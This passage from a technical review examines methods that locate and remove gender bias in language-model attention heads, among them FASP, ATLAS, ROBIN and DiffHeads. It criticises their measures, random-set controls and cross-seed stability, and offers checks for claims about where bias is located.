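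The random sets give better evidence about where gender information is located. In GPT-2, the best random set achieved 83% of FASP's reduction in bias, with slightly better perplexity. It was the best of several draws, so a typical random set would have done worse. Still, a large reduction in bias in this model is weak evidence that the removed heads were special. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, the best random set hardly helped, so the choice of heads clearly mattered there. The model with the lowest bias in the table has a perplexity of 54 million, which fits the researchers' remark that meaningless text gets a low bias score.

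### Effects on other biases

Zayed and colleagues also measured each head's effect on bias about race, nationality, sexual orientation and religion in three small models. Heads that increased gender bias tended to increase the other biases too, except for religious bias, whose correlation with gender bias was absent or slightly negative. In GPT-2, removing head 136 reduced all five biases, and head 133 affected four of them. If the numbering runs through the layers in order, both heads are in the last layer.

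Removing heads chosen by their gender scores also lowered bias about race, nationality and sexual orientation in all three models. Religious bias fell in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo but rose slightly in DistilGPT-2. Switching off the sets of heads that Dasu and colleagues found for gender lowered bias about race, nationality, sexual orientation and age in all six models. The largest relative fall was 65%, for age bias in GPT-J.

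This is useful for reducing toxic text, but it makes the heads less likely to be specifically about gender. All these scores are differences in toxicity between groups. Suppose a head makes the model's language more hostile whatever the topic, and removing it halves the toxicity for two groups from 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.3 and 0.4. The bias falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the same would happen for race or age. The smaller difference benefits people in the worse-off group, even though the head never carried information about which group the text described. Comparing average toxicity before and after the removal would help to test this explanation.

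### Weakening attention in chosen layers

Removing a head changes the model for every prompt. Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Attention Speaks Volumes*, instead adjust attention separately for each prompt. Their method, ATLAS, is for ambiguous questions about two people. One of their examples mentions a grandson and a grandfather trying to book a cab, then asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. They measure the model's preference between the two answers:

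b = P(likelier person) / P(other person)

score = average over prompts of exp(1 − b)

The score is 1 when the two people are equally likely, 0.37 when one is twice as likely as the other, and close to 0 when one is ten times as likely.

In Adiga and colleagues' 2024 preprint, ATLAS takes each prompt and finds the layer whose heads, on average, attend most strongly from the last token to the more likely person. It multiplies that attention by a factor between 0.01 and 1, trying smaller factors as long as b moves closer to 1. It then repeats this for two more layers. On questions about gender identity, the score rose from 0.34 to 0.72 in GPT-J and from 0.50 to 0.67 in Llama 3. The published version reports that perplexity rose by only 0.34% on average.

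This success partly follows from the method, because ATLAS adjusts the model on each test prompt to bring the two probabilities as close together as it can, and the score measures how close they are. On the questions about gender identity, GPT-J switched to the other person in 53.6% of cases, so the adjustment often reversed the model's preference instead of just weakening it.

Both versions conclude that bias is concentrated in about the last third of the layers. In GPT-J, adjusting the three top-ranked layers worked better than adjusting three random ones. But the ranking almost guarantees this, because ATLAS selects the layers where it can make the largest change. If a layer gives the likelier person an attention weight of 0.30, multiplying that weight by 0.1 removes 0.27, whereas a weight of 0.01 can't be reduced by more than 0.01. ATLAS selects layers this way whether the model prefers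 that person because of a stereotype or because of the order in which the text mentions the two people.

The researchers also tried ranking layers by the difference in attention between the two people, which they considered more intuitive, but this reduced bias less. The layers with the largest difference were therefore not the best ones to adjust.

### Removing only part of a head's output

Zeroing a head deletes everything it contributes. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) tests a gentler alternative called ROBIN, which separates the choice of heads from the choice of how to alter them.

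ROBIN ranks heads using 1,584 pairs of WinoBias sentences that differ only in their pronouns. For each sentence it computes the gradient of the model's error on the pronoun with respect to a head's attention weights, and records the gradient's size, g. Each head then gets two scores:

G = average of g over all sentences

C = average of g² over all sentences

G is high for heads that respond moderately to many sentences. Squaring gives extra weight to large values, so C favours heads that respond strongly to a few sentences. ROBIN puts the two scores on a common scale, adds them, and selects the top 20 heads.

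It then looks for the directions in which a selected head's output changes with gender. For up to 400 pairs, it subtracts the head's output at the pronoun in one sentence from its output in the other. A singular value decomposition of these differences finds the four directions that account for most of their variation. In these models a head's output has 64 dimensions before the final projection. ROBIN projects these four directions, the rows of V, out of the output x:

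x′ = x − VᵀV x

Suppose a head outputs (1, 3) for "she" and (−1, 3) for "he", where the second number helps the model with grammar. Zeroing the head gives (0, 0) for both pronouns. Removing only the first direction gives (0, 3) for both, which makes them indistinguishable but keeps the grammatical information.

Jahan compared ROBIN with zeroing the top 20 heads ranked by G alone or by C alone. The gap in this table is 100 times the average absolute difference between the model's probabilities for the two pronouns, not the gap in accuracy that Limisiewicz and colleagues measured on WinoBias.

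| Model | Measure | Unmodified | Zeroing, ranked by G | Zeroing, ranked by C | ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Gap | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 2.51 |
| | Perplexity | 13.56 | 25.16 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
| BERT | Gap | 45.97 | 20.73 | 27.08 | 19.14 |
| | Perplexity | 12.11 | 13.43 | 15.93 | 11.98 |
| DistilGPT-2 | Gap | 14.65 | 4.49 | 4.18 | 6.95 |
| | Perplexity | 126.23 | 311.88 | 250.00 | 135.29 |
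| GPT-2 | Gap | 15.34 | 10.50 | 10.50 | 9.78 |
| | Perplexity | 71.35 | 96.31 | 96.31 | 75.59 |

On BERT, ROBIN more than halved the gap with no loss in language modelling. On DistilGPT-2, zeroing raised perplexity from 126 to as much as 312, while ROBIN raised it only to 135. But zeroing closed the gap further than ROBIN in both distilled models. Each has 72 heads, so 20 heads are 28% of the total, compared with 14% in BERT and GPT-2.

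The advantage in perplexity comes mainly from how ROBIN alters the heads, because the three rankings are nearly the same. In each model, their top-20 lists share 15 to 20 heads. A few heads can still matter, since the two zeroing methods in BERT differ in at most five heads but their gaps differ by more than six points.

Jahan used WinoBias to rank the heads, find the directions and test the result, and acknowledges that the method may have specialised to those sentences. Scores on StereoSet, a separate benchmark, did not improve consistently. BERT's stereotype score moved from 54.75 to 55.75 and GPT-2's from 60.16 to 61.68, both slightly further from the neutral value of 50. StereoSet covers more than gender, so these results don't prove that ROBIN failed on gender, but they provide no evidence that the improvement extends beyond WinoBias.

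### A gap that shrinks when a model loses confidence

Like the score in causal tracing, this gap is an absolute difference between probabilities, so it can fall even if the model's preference stays the same. If damage lowers "he" from 0.6 to 0.06 and "she" from 0.2 to 0.02, the gap shrinks tenfold, but "he" is still three times as likely as "she".

This could explain most of the drop in the gap after zeroing in DistilGPT-2. When the model's perplexity rose from 126 to 312, the typical probability it gave to the correct word fell by a factor of 2.5. If the probabilities of both pronouns had fallen by the same factor, the gap between them would have dropped from 14.65 to 5.9 with no change in the model's relative preference. The measured gap was 4.49.

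General damage cannot explain ROBIN's results in the same way, because perplexity changed so little. But ROBIN could still have damaged the model's predictions of pronouns, since it removes the directions that distinguish them. If pronouns made up 1% of the test text and their probabilities fell tenfold, perplexity would rise by only 2.3%. The average probability of each pronoun, or the logarithm of their ratio, would show whether this happened.

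The gap also doesn't show which pronoun is more probable. A model that gives "he" a probability of 0.3 and "she" 0.1 after every occupation has a gap of 20, the same as a model that gives the higher probability to "she" for nurses and "he" for mechanics by that margin. Only the second model distinguishes between occupations. A smaller gap could therefore mean that the stereotype has weakened, or only that a general preference for one pronoun has.

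### What a successful edit proves about location

If changing some heads lowers a bias score, those heads can influence the score. The bias may still originate elsewhere, and changing other heads might work equally well.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives an example involving truthfulness. It starts from an existing method that uses probes to find the 16 heads, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, from which truthfulness is easiest to decode. The method adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output, pointing from the head's average for false answers towards its average for true ones. This made the model more truthful and worked far better on the selected heads than on 16 sets of random heads, which by the usual standard counts as successful localisation.

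They then replaced the fixed vectors with edits trained to produce truthful answers. With these edits, random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both worked about as well as training the output weights of all the heads. When they tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five each matched the result of training all the heads' output weights, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

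The original random control was misleading because the method used the same data to choose the heads and to construct the edits. In a head where a probe can barely tell true from false answers, the difference between the two averages is mostly noise, so the edit does little. Jahan reports no control that applies ROBIN to random heads. Such a control would be useful, but in a head that barely responds to pronouns, ROBIN's four directions would also be mostly noise, so a poor result would not show that the head is a bad place to reduce bias.

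These findings apply less directly to FASP, because a trained edit can add new information to a head, while pruning can only remove it. If removing a head reliably lowers bias, the head was contributing to the score in some way. But a search over many sets of heads can still find one that lowers the score without removing the stereotype. Suppose the word embeddings favour "he" after "surgeon", and an unrelated head slightly favours "he" in every sentence. Removing that head makes the model look less biased about surgeons, although the stereotype remains in the embeddings.

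Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether localisation helps to choose where to edit. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, such as the country a city is in. They tried to replace each fact with a false one by changing the feed-forward weights in one layer at a time. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing result for each fact and layer raised this to 94.8%. In layer 6, the standard place for such edits, success was slightly lower for facts that tracing had located there.

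Average edit success was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result held when success varied more. With other editing methods and aims, including erasing a fact, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have added to the hidden state. They conclude that tracing and editing address different questions, so tracing can correctly show where the model carries a fact without identifying the best place to change it.

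For gender, Joniak and Aizawa came closest to successfully using pruning as a guide to where to debias a model. Their pruning mostly affected BERT's intermediate layers, so they fine-tuned the model again without pruning, applying the debiasing objective only to layers 1 to 4. In the more effective version, StereoSet's gender score fell from 62.8 to 53.5, compared with 56.9 when they applied the objective to all layers. The GLUE average was 74.7, slightly below the 75.2 for all layers and well below the original 79.3. Two of three SEAT scores moved further from zero. They did not try four other intermediate layers, so the improvement may come from applying the objective to any small group of middle layers.

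## Do the scores that single out "bias heads" measure bias?

Switching off a head can lower a bias score even if the head has little to do with bias, so researchers need to know what their ranking of heads measures. *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (Han, Song and colleagues, July 2026) reported that switching off a small set of heads roughly halved the unfair answers of two language models. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (November 2026), Alam rebuilt the method on the same models and found that the method's scores for heads depended mostly on which prompt the model received. Switching off the selected heads did not make the answers fairer, apart from one apparent gain in a model that was producing broken text.

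### How DiffHeads selects heads

Han and colleagues' method, DiffHeads, uses questions that offer two groups, such as "Who do you think is more trustworthy? Men or women." An answer counts as unfair if it chooses either group and fair if it declines to generalise. The researchers asked each question once with an instruction to answer directly without reasoning and once with "Let's think step by step" added. Step-by-step prompting made unfair answers less common in all eight models they tested, by 62% to 92% when the question came in a single message. They suspected that direct answers depend on a few heads that stay mostly inactive during step-by-step answers.

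They looked for these heads in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

1. Collect answers to both kinds of prompt, and have another language model label each one fair or unfair.
2. Score how much each head contributes to each answer.
3. Select the heads that rank near the top for unfair answers but not for fair ones.
4. Set the output of the selected heads to zero whenever the model answers a question.

The score compares what a head adds to the residual stream with a reference direction, which comes from the first few tokens of the answer:

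score = average over answer tokens of [max(0, c · v)]²

Here c is the head's contribution at one token and v is the reference direction. If c · v is 2, −1 and 1 at three tokens, the score is (4 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 1.67. A head scores highly if its contributions often point in the direction of the answer's opening words. The researchers then standardise the scores within each layer to compare heads across layers.

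These are the percentages of unfair answers. In the two-message version, the user first asks who is more trustworthy and names the two groups only in the second message.

| Model and format | Prompt | Original | Random heads off | DiffHeads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, one message | Direct | 57.9 | 68.1 | 28.5 |
| Llama, two messages | Direct | 47.5 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen, one message | Direct | 31.7 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
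| Qwen, two messages | Direct | 83.1 | 85.3 | 53.6 |
| Llama, one message | Step by step | 22.1 | 21.6 | 14.0 |
| Llama, two messages | Step by step | 26.5 | 31.8 | 15.7 |
| Qwen, one message | Step by step | 3.5 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Qwen, two messages | Step by step | 5.9 | 7.6 | 2.2 |

The average for direct answers fell by 49.4% and the average for step-by-step answers by 40.3%.

Other evidence supports the method. The answers used to select the heads did not overlap with the 2,516 test questions. Five experts labelled 200 answers, and their majority verdict matched the automatic judge's on 97% of direct answers and 91% of step-by-step ones. The researchers also tested DiffHeads on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes on which, they argue, a model cannot improve its score by refusing to answer. DiffHeads reduced the unfairness score from 13.56 to 5.45, while step-by-step prompting reduced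 it to 7.23 and the pruning method FASP to 10.22. The models kept most of their general ability, although Llama's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.1% on mathematics and from 58.8% to 52.1% on general knowledge.

One of the paper's own experiments is harder to reconcile with its explanation. Before the main test, the researchers switched off heads in Qwen's last layer that attended strongly during unfair answers. This changed the unfairness score by up to 17 points for direct answers and 60 points for step-by-step ones, compared with 2 and 7 points for heads linked to fair answers. Their graph shows only the size of the change, but they describe it in the text as an increase. An increase would mean that these heads had been limiting unfairness rather than producing it.

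The outcome is also a narrow one. Han and colleagues' 2025 preprint prints the judge's instructions, which count a refusal as fair. In one of its examples, the judge marks an answer as unfair for stating that research shows women are more likely to take on caregiving. The score therefore largely measures how willing a model is to choose between groups. A model could refuse every such question and still recognise fewer female surgeons than male ones, so a lower score says little about the equalized-odds gap. (The BBQ result only partly removes this concern, because for many of its questions the correct option is that the text doesn't give enough information.)

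### Unfair answers are also short answers

Alam first confirmed the behaviour that DiffHeads relies on. On 60 questions, Qwen gave unfair answers to 80% of the direct prompts, and 22.5% of its classifiable step-by-step answers were unfair. Llama's figures were similar.

But the fair and unfair answers also differed in length. Qwen's unfair answers averaged 34.5 tokens and its fair ones 104.8, since naming a group takes fewer words than explaining a refusal to name one. To check whether the scores reflected bias or just length, Alam made two maps of all the heads. The first showed each head's average score on unfair answers minus its average on fair ones. The second compared long answers with short ones, regardless of fairness.

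The two maps had a correlation of −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. The correlations are negative because the unfair answers were the short ones. Nine of Qwen's ten highest-scoring "bias heads" were also among the ten heads most strongly linked to short answers. Maps made from separate halves of the data agreed closely, so the maps were not just noise.

Length and fairness were almost inseparable in the data Alam used for all these checks, so the checks could not show which of the two mattered. They did seem to support the obvious conclusion that DiffHeads finds heads for short answers. The correlation stayed strong when Alam used only direct answers, and scoring just the first 12 tokens of every answer hardly weakened it.

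### Separating length from the prompt

Alam therefore varied answer length by using four prompts that asked for different kinds of answer. If length determined the scores, they should have risen or fallen steadily from the prompt with the shortest answers to the one with the longest, but they did not. Among the answers to a single prompt, length explained only 1% of the variance in the selected heads' scores. That prompt asks for terse answers, whose lengths probably vary little, so the lack of a steady trend across prompts is more convincing.

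The choice of prompt explained 64% of the variance on its own. Adding it to length and the fairness label explained a further 26%. The four prompts differ in wording, instruction position and answer format, so the experiment does not show which of these the heads respond to.

The method's own data make such a mix-up easy. Of Qwen's 57 unfair answers, 48 came from direct prompts. Of its 43 fair answers, only 12 did. Imagine a head that scores 1 whenever the prompt asks for a direct answer and 0 otherwise, whatever the answer contains:

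average score on unfair answers = 48/57 = 0.84

average score on fair answers = 12/43 = 0.28

This head would look strongly biased even though it responds only to the instruction. Han and colleagues argue that their two sets of answers are comparable because every question appears with both prompts. Using both prompts balances the questions, but the instruction still differs between the fair and unfair sets.

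Using a single prompt would remove this problem but leave another. Among the terse answers, the fairness label had a correlation of 0.95 with whether the answer named one of the groups, a value that a single mismatch in 60 answers can produce. The two coincide partly by definition, since under Alam's labelling rule, an answer is unfair if it opens with a group's name. A head that helps to write words like "men" and "women" would therefore rank the same as a head that carries a stereotype, and no analysis of these answers could tell them apart.

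Alam argues that this problem extends to methods that compare sentences differing only in a word such as "she" or "he". Such a comparison can find a head that responds to the word, but calling it a bias head requires further evidence. *BiasGym* (2025), a related method, trains a model to associate a special token with a stereotype. It then compares biased answers to prompts containing the token with unbiased answers to prompts without it, and zeroes the heads that favour the biased answers. This comparison could likewise pick out heads that only recognise the token.

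If researchers only want to find where a model represents gender, heads that respond to "she" or "he" are what they are looking for. The criticism applies when they also describe those heads as the source of unfairness.

### Switching off the selected heads

Alam then tested the heads on 80 new questions. The DiffHeads paper does not fully specify the reference direction, so Alam tried two versions, one from the same layer as the head and one from the final layer. The unfairness rate is the share of classifiable answers that were unfair.

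| Model and reference direction | Change in unfairness rate | Answers that became fair | Answers that became unfair | Unclassifiable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, final layer | +0.013 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen, same layer | +0.111 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama, same layer | +0.086 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Llama, final layer | −0.127 | not reported | not reported | 25 |

In the first three tests, more answers became unfair than fair. Only the second change was statistically significant. The fourth test appeared to show an improvement, but 25 of its 80 answers (31%) could not be classified.

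To check whether the experiment was simply too weak to detect an effect, Alam reversed the selection rule and switched off heads that ranked highly for fair answers but not for unfair ones. In Qwen, eight answers changed from fair to unfair and none changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of all eight going the same way would be 2 × 0.5⁸, or 0.008. In Llama, all 13 changes went from fair to unfair. The combined p-value is 0.000027, and the results largely held under the other reference direction, which selected mostly different heads. So the experiment could detect an effect of switching off heads, at least when doing so destroyed refusals.

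The reversed rule also raises doubt about the score itself. With the same-layer reference direction, removing Qwen's supposed bias heads destroyed refusals, and so did removing the opposite set. The score may therefore select heads involved in refusing with either rule.

The audit also did not find the high-scoring heads in the last layers, where Han and colleagues had expected them. With the same-layer direction, the last four layers accounted for 6.7% of the measured preference for unfair answers in Qwen and 7.3% in Llama, about half of what a random arrangement would give. With the final-layer direction, Qwen's share was close to chance and Llama's was slightly below it.

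### One random set is not enough

Han and colleagues compared their heads with randomly chosen ones, which mostly made the models less fair. Alam drew ten random sets for each model, taking the same number of heads from each layer as in the selected set. After excluding sets that broke the model, one for Qwen and two for Llama, the unfairness rates were:

| Model | No heads removed | Lowest random set | Highest random set |
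|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.762 | 0.641 | 1.000 |
| Llama | 0.709 | 0.603 | 0.886 |

A researcher who drew only one random set of heads for Qwen could have concluded that removing random heads makes the model 12 points fairer or 24 points less fair. For each model, the effect of removing the heads that the first version of the method selected was well inside the range for random sets.

Han and colleagues reported reductions of 21 to 29 points for direct answers, more than any usable random set of heads achieved in the audit. If the audit's ranges apply to their experiment, luck in choosing heads is unlikely to explain the whole result. But the comparison is rough, because the two papers used different questions and prompts, and perhaps different numbers of heads.

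Random sets of heads vary just as much in other kinds of model. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers questions about images. They forced sets of 100 heads to attend to either the right or the wrong picture in a grid, and measured the resulting difference in the probability of the right answer. For random sets from matching layers, the difference ranged from −0.34 to +0.84. None of the 12 selected sets did significantly better than its random counterparts.

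In a second test, they stopped the heads from reading the image. Two of the selected sets did more damage than any of the 250 random sets drawn for comparison. So some localisations hold up even when random results vary widely. The gender heads that Yasser and colleagues found in CLIP also did clearly better than random heads from the same layers.

The result from a single random set can be typical in one model and misleading in another. For Pythia 1B, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a score of 4.05% before any ablation and 36.05% after removing one random set. Eight more random sets gave an average of 8.02%, and none exceeded 28.30%. In OLMo 1B, results varied by only about one percentage point across random sets.

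### Broken output that counts as fair

The apparent gain in Llama shows how damage can look like fairness. Of its 80 answers, 25 were unclassifiable and about 32 of the other 55 were unfair. The result depends on how a researcher treats the 25:

| Treatment of the 25 unclassifiable answers | Unfairness rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 32/55 = 0.58 |
| Count them as fair | 32/80 = 0.40 |
| Count them as unfair | 57/80 = 0.71 |

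The rate before any ablation was 0.709. Excluding the broken answers gives a modest improvement, and counting them as fair gives a large one. If all of them would otherwise have been unfair, there was no improvement. Alam admits that an earlier version of the analysis counted broken answers as "not unfair".

Damage can be less obvious than this. In an earlier test on Qwen, one random set seemed to turn 19 of 100 answers from unfair to fair. Fourteen of the 19 contained faults such as "People from the the north", and the labelling rule had treated them as noncommittal. After Alam removed every faulty answer from the comparison, the effect disappeared.

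Dasu and colleagues had noticed this problem too, but according to Alam, no paper on this kind of method reports how many answers break on its own fairness test. Perplexity can miss damage that occurs only on that test. Llama's good mathematics results after DiffHeads suggest that the model still worked in general, but they do not show how many of its answers about men and women were intact.

### How far to trust the audit

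Alam selected heads with 60 questions and contrasts this with the 2,516 in the original work. Han and colleagues selected their heads from samples of 100 answers, however, so the selection samples differed less than those figures suggest. The audit's tests used 80 questions, far fewer than the original tests, but enough to reveal a halving of unfairness. In Qwen, a halving would have meant about 30 fewer unfair answers, but at most one answer became fair.

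Other differences are more serious. Alam ran both models with weights compressed to 4 bits, which could affect the scores of individual heads. Alam also gave the models a persona that encouraged stereotyped answers, because with a neutral prompt Qwen gave only five unfair answers to the 60 questions. On one set of questions, dropping the persona lowered the unfairness rate from 0.967 to 0.180, while switching off the selected heads had no effect. Heads that influence answers under ordinary prompts might matter less when the prompt encourages stereotypes this strongly.

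A simple rule assigned the labels using the first 250 characters of each answer. One person checked 120 answers and agreed with the rule on 87% of them. Switching off heads more than doubled the length of the answers, so more of them ran past the 250-character limit. Correcting for this made the selected heads look slightly worse, but the correction is based on very few examples.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the audit tested the same method as the original paper. That paper doesn't state how many heads to select, and its formula for the selected set doesn't match its diagram. Alam followed the diagram and did not compare the results with the original program's, although the published paper links to the code. Changing the reference direction replaced most of the heads in the opposite sets, so the original program may well select still other heads.

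The audit is therefore only moderate evidence that DiffHeads fails to reduce unfairness. It makes a stronger case against interpreting the original reductions as evidence that the heads carry stereotypes, because the overlap between prompt, label and group names follows from the method's design. This objection applies even if the reductions hold up. Han and colleagues do not appear to have replied as of early December 2026.

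### Necessary, decodable and reversible, yet not transferable

Evidence about a head can also be sound and still not support the role that researchers give it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks involved arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. The study separates four properties of a head:

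- Removing it harms the task more than it harms other tasks.
- A probe can read from it which task or operation the prompt requests.
- After the head has been zeroed, restoring its original output for the same prompt repairs the harm.
- Moving its output into a different prompt transfers the operation, for example from addition to subtraction.

The first three are common grounds for saying that a head performs an operation. The fourth is a stricter test, because the information has to work in a new context.

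Qwen's handling of clock times shows how one of the properties can be present without another. Removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the most important head's output while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the harm from removing it. Quirke then copied this head's output from a prompt about adding hours into one about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, which looks like a successful transfer.

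A control experiment ruled this out. When the copied output came from another prompt with the same operation as the target, the log-probability of that prompt's answer rose by 1.338. The copy carried over general features of the source prompt, such as its numbers or format, rather than the instruction to add.

The full test covered about eight of the 15 model-task combinations, and none of the heads tested clearly transferred an operation. Sometimes the copied output had no effect, and sometimes a control had just as large an effect.

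Quirke also checked that the general technique can succeed. Adding a known task vector to a prompt that did not specify the task raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified something else, which is the harder condition under which the heads were tested. In a tiny model trained for the purpose, a different vector overrode the prompt 94% of the time, but only in one of three training runs. The heads' failures therefore do not prove that they lack transferable information.

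None of these tasks concerns gender. The swapping experiments on GPT-2 go further than zeroing, since they move a head's values from a "he" sentence into a "she" sentence, but the two sentences are otherwise identical. A gender version of the stricter test would take a head's output from "The nurse lost her keys" and insert it into an unrelated sentence about a man. The control would insert the output from "The nurse lost his keys" instead. If only the first made "she" more likely, the head would be carrying gender information in a form that works in other sentences.

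### Checks for a claim about location

An attention head's score is meaningful only if the program actually removes that head. GPT-2 small joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into one list of 768 numbers, then multiplies the list by output weights that mix the heads together. To remove one head, the program must zero that head's 64 numbers before the multiplication. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports that an existing program zeroed 64 numbers afterwards, which removed part of every head's contribution. On a task that involves repeating a word, the effects measured by the faulty and corrected versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads. Alam had to discard two runs in which the heads had stayed on without any warning, because the result looks exactly the same as when heads are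 removed and have no effect.

With the corrected program, Huang chose five heads using half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, more than in any of 1,000 random draws of five heads. The same removals also made the right answers to arithmetic questions less likely, which accuracy could not have shown because GPT-2 already got every question wrong. The effect was larger on copying than on arithmetic, but the difference was not clearly greater than for random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger repeat), so there was no reliable evidence that the chosen heads were specific to copying.

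These results suggest the following checks for any claim that certain heads carry gender or cause bias:

1. Confirm on a few examples that the program changes the intended head and nothing else.
2. Select the heads on one set of texts and test them on another, using a measure that played no part in the selection.
3. Rank the heads by an obvious alternative, such as answer length or the type of prompt. If the rankings agree, vary the alternative in an experiment.
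4. Compare the selected heads with at least ten random sets from the same layers, and report the full range.
5. Test heads chosen by the opposite rule, to show that the experiment can detect an effect.
6. Count broken answers, and report the result with and without them.
7. Measure the effect on unrelated tasks and on other kinds of bias.
8. To claim that a head carries gender in a reusable form, insert its output into an unrelated sentence, with a control that differs only in gender.

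The seventh check can change how to interpret a result that passes the others. When Yasser and colleagues removed the heads selected for age, CLIP's measured gender bias fell by 0.015, almost as much as when they removed the gender heads. Most of this drop came from the one head in both sets.

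## Do findings carry over to a retrained, distilled or larger model?

A list of gender heads applies only to the network in which researchers found them. If someone retrains the same design from a different random start, the heads with those numbers may do something else. Broader findings carry over better. In GPT-2 models of different sizes, for example, a similar share of the heads produces the gender effect, and the strongest ones lie at a similar depth. Researchers need to test each model separately to see whether removing heads makes its predictions fairer.

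### What head numbers mean in another model

The order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping all the weights of heads 3 and 7 would leave every prediction unchanged. Twelve heads have 12!, or about 479 million, possible orders, and the twelve layers of BERT base together have about 10¹⁰⁴. Two networks trained from different random starting weights could learn the same 144 heads in a different order. They could also learn different heads, in which case no reordering would make the two networks match.

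Head numbers remain comparable when one model starts from another's weights. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so head 10 of layer 5 in a fine-tuned GPT-2 is an altered version of the same head in the original. Head numbers also remain comparable when the weights stay the same and only the task changes. In each of their translation models, Manna and colleagues found that largely the same heads attended most to "he" or "she" across target languages. Layers have a fixed order, so researchers can compare relative depth even between unrelated models.

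### Training again from scratch

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. In one of four tasks, the model had to follow a clause about a named person with "she" or "he". The researchers paired prompts that called for different answers, copied the outputs of selected heads at the last token from one prompt to the other, and checked whether the model switched its answer. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the answer switched for more than 90% of the prompts.

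The smallest sufficient sets found for pronoun gender and for subject-verb agreement had two to four heads. A few heads were therefore still sufficient after retraining, at least for this legitimate use of gender, but the result might differ for stereotypes.

The number of heads needed can vary a lot between runs. On the task with John and Mary, one head was enough in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs, while the smallest set found in the remaining run had five. All ten models were 91% to 99% accurate. Copying the best single head switched the answer for 99.4% of the prompts in one run and only 23.6% in another, so two teams that each studied one of these models could have reached very different conclusions.

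The cut-off exaggerates some of these differences, because a set that works for 91% of prompts counts as sufficient and one that works for 89% does not. Small samples make this worse. Sets that fell short of the cut-off by at most two percentage points still passed 38% of the time when tested on 100 prompts. The main Winogender results for GPT-2 small come from 21 sentences.

The heads also change while a model is still training. In one run, accuracy on the John and Mary task stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the final step, 143,000. Over that period, the share of prompts for which the best single head was enough fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

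Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, saw similar turnover in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In Pythia-160m, a head that copied the correct name in the John and Mary task stopped doing so after about 30 billion tokens of training, and other heads took over. The model still solved the task in much the same steps. Tigges and colleagues also studied sentences such as "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", where the model should continue with "he". The components involved sometimes changed substantially even late in training. They checked the steps only for the John and Mary task, so it is unknown whether the steps stayed the same for these sentences.

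Retraining can also change the bias that researchers are trying to locate. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) reports that the bias scores of individual professions correlated at only about 0.60 between pretraining runs with different seeds. One run's scores therefore account for about 36% of the variation in another's.

Some of this variation comes from the tests. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes. They found large differences in gender-bias scores and suspected that the benchmarks were unreliable. CrowS-Pairs has 262 pairs about gender, so a model choosing at random would typically score about 3 points above or below 50.

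A stable overall score can hide larger changes in one kind of bias. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten seeds of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The overall CrowS-Pairs score varied by 3.94 points between seeds, but the physical-appearance score varied by 19.44. The seed closest to the unbiased score of 50 on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, so no seed was reliably the least biased.

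### Fine-tuning the same model again

When Leteno and colleagues fine-tuned BERT a second time, different heads stood out. This could be chance or a real change in the heads' roles. It can't be that the same heads had different numbers in the two models, because both started from the same pretrained heads.

A researcher could separate these explanations by first measuring how repeatable the effects are within one model. Suppose the effects of the twelve removals on one half of the test biographies correlate at 0.3 with the effects on the other half. If the heads play the same roles after a second fine-tuning, the effects on one half in the first model should also correlate at about 0.3 with the effects on the other half in the second model. A correlation near zero, repeated over several fine-tunings, would suggest that the roles had changed. Leteno and colleagues report neither the within-model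 nor the between-model correlation.

Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, compared GPT-2 small with copies that had gone through further training. They debiased some copies with text in which they had swapped the gendered words, fine-tuned others to detect toxic comments, and did both to a third kind. They then searched for heads on WinoBias by swapping attention weights, as Vig and colleagues had done, and measured the total effect of replacing an occupation with "man" or "woman":

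| Version of GPT-2 small | Layers of the top heads | Total effect for occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2.865 |
| Debiased | 1 and 5 | 2.046 |
| Fine-tuned on toxicity | 10 | 0.122 |
| Debiased, then fine-tuned | 0 | 0.116 |

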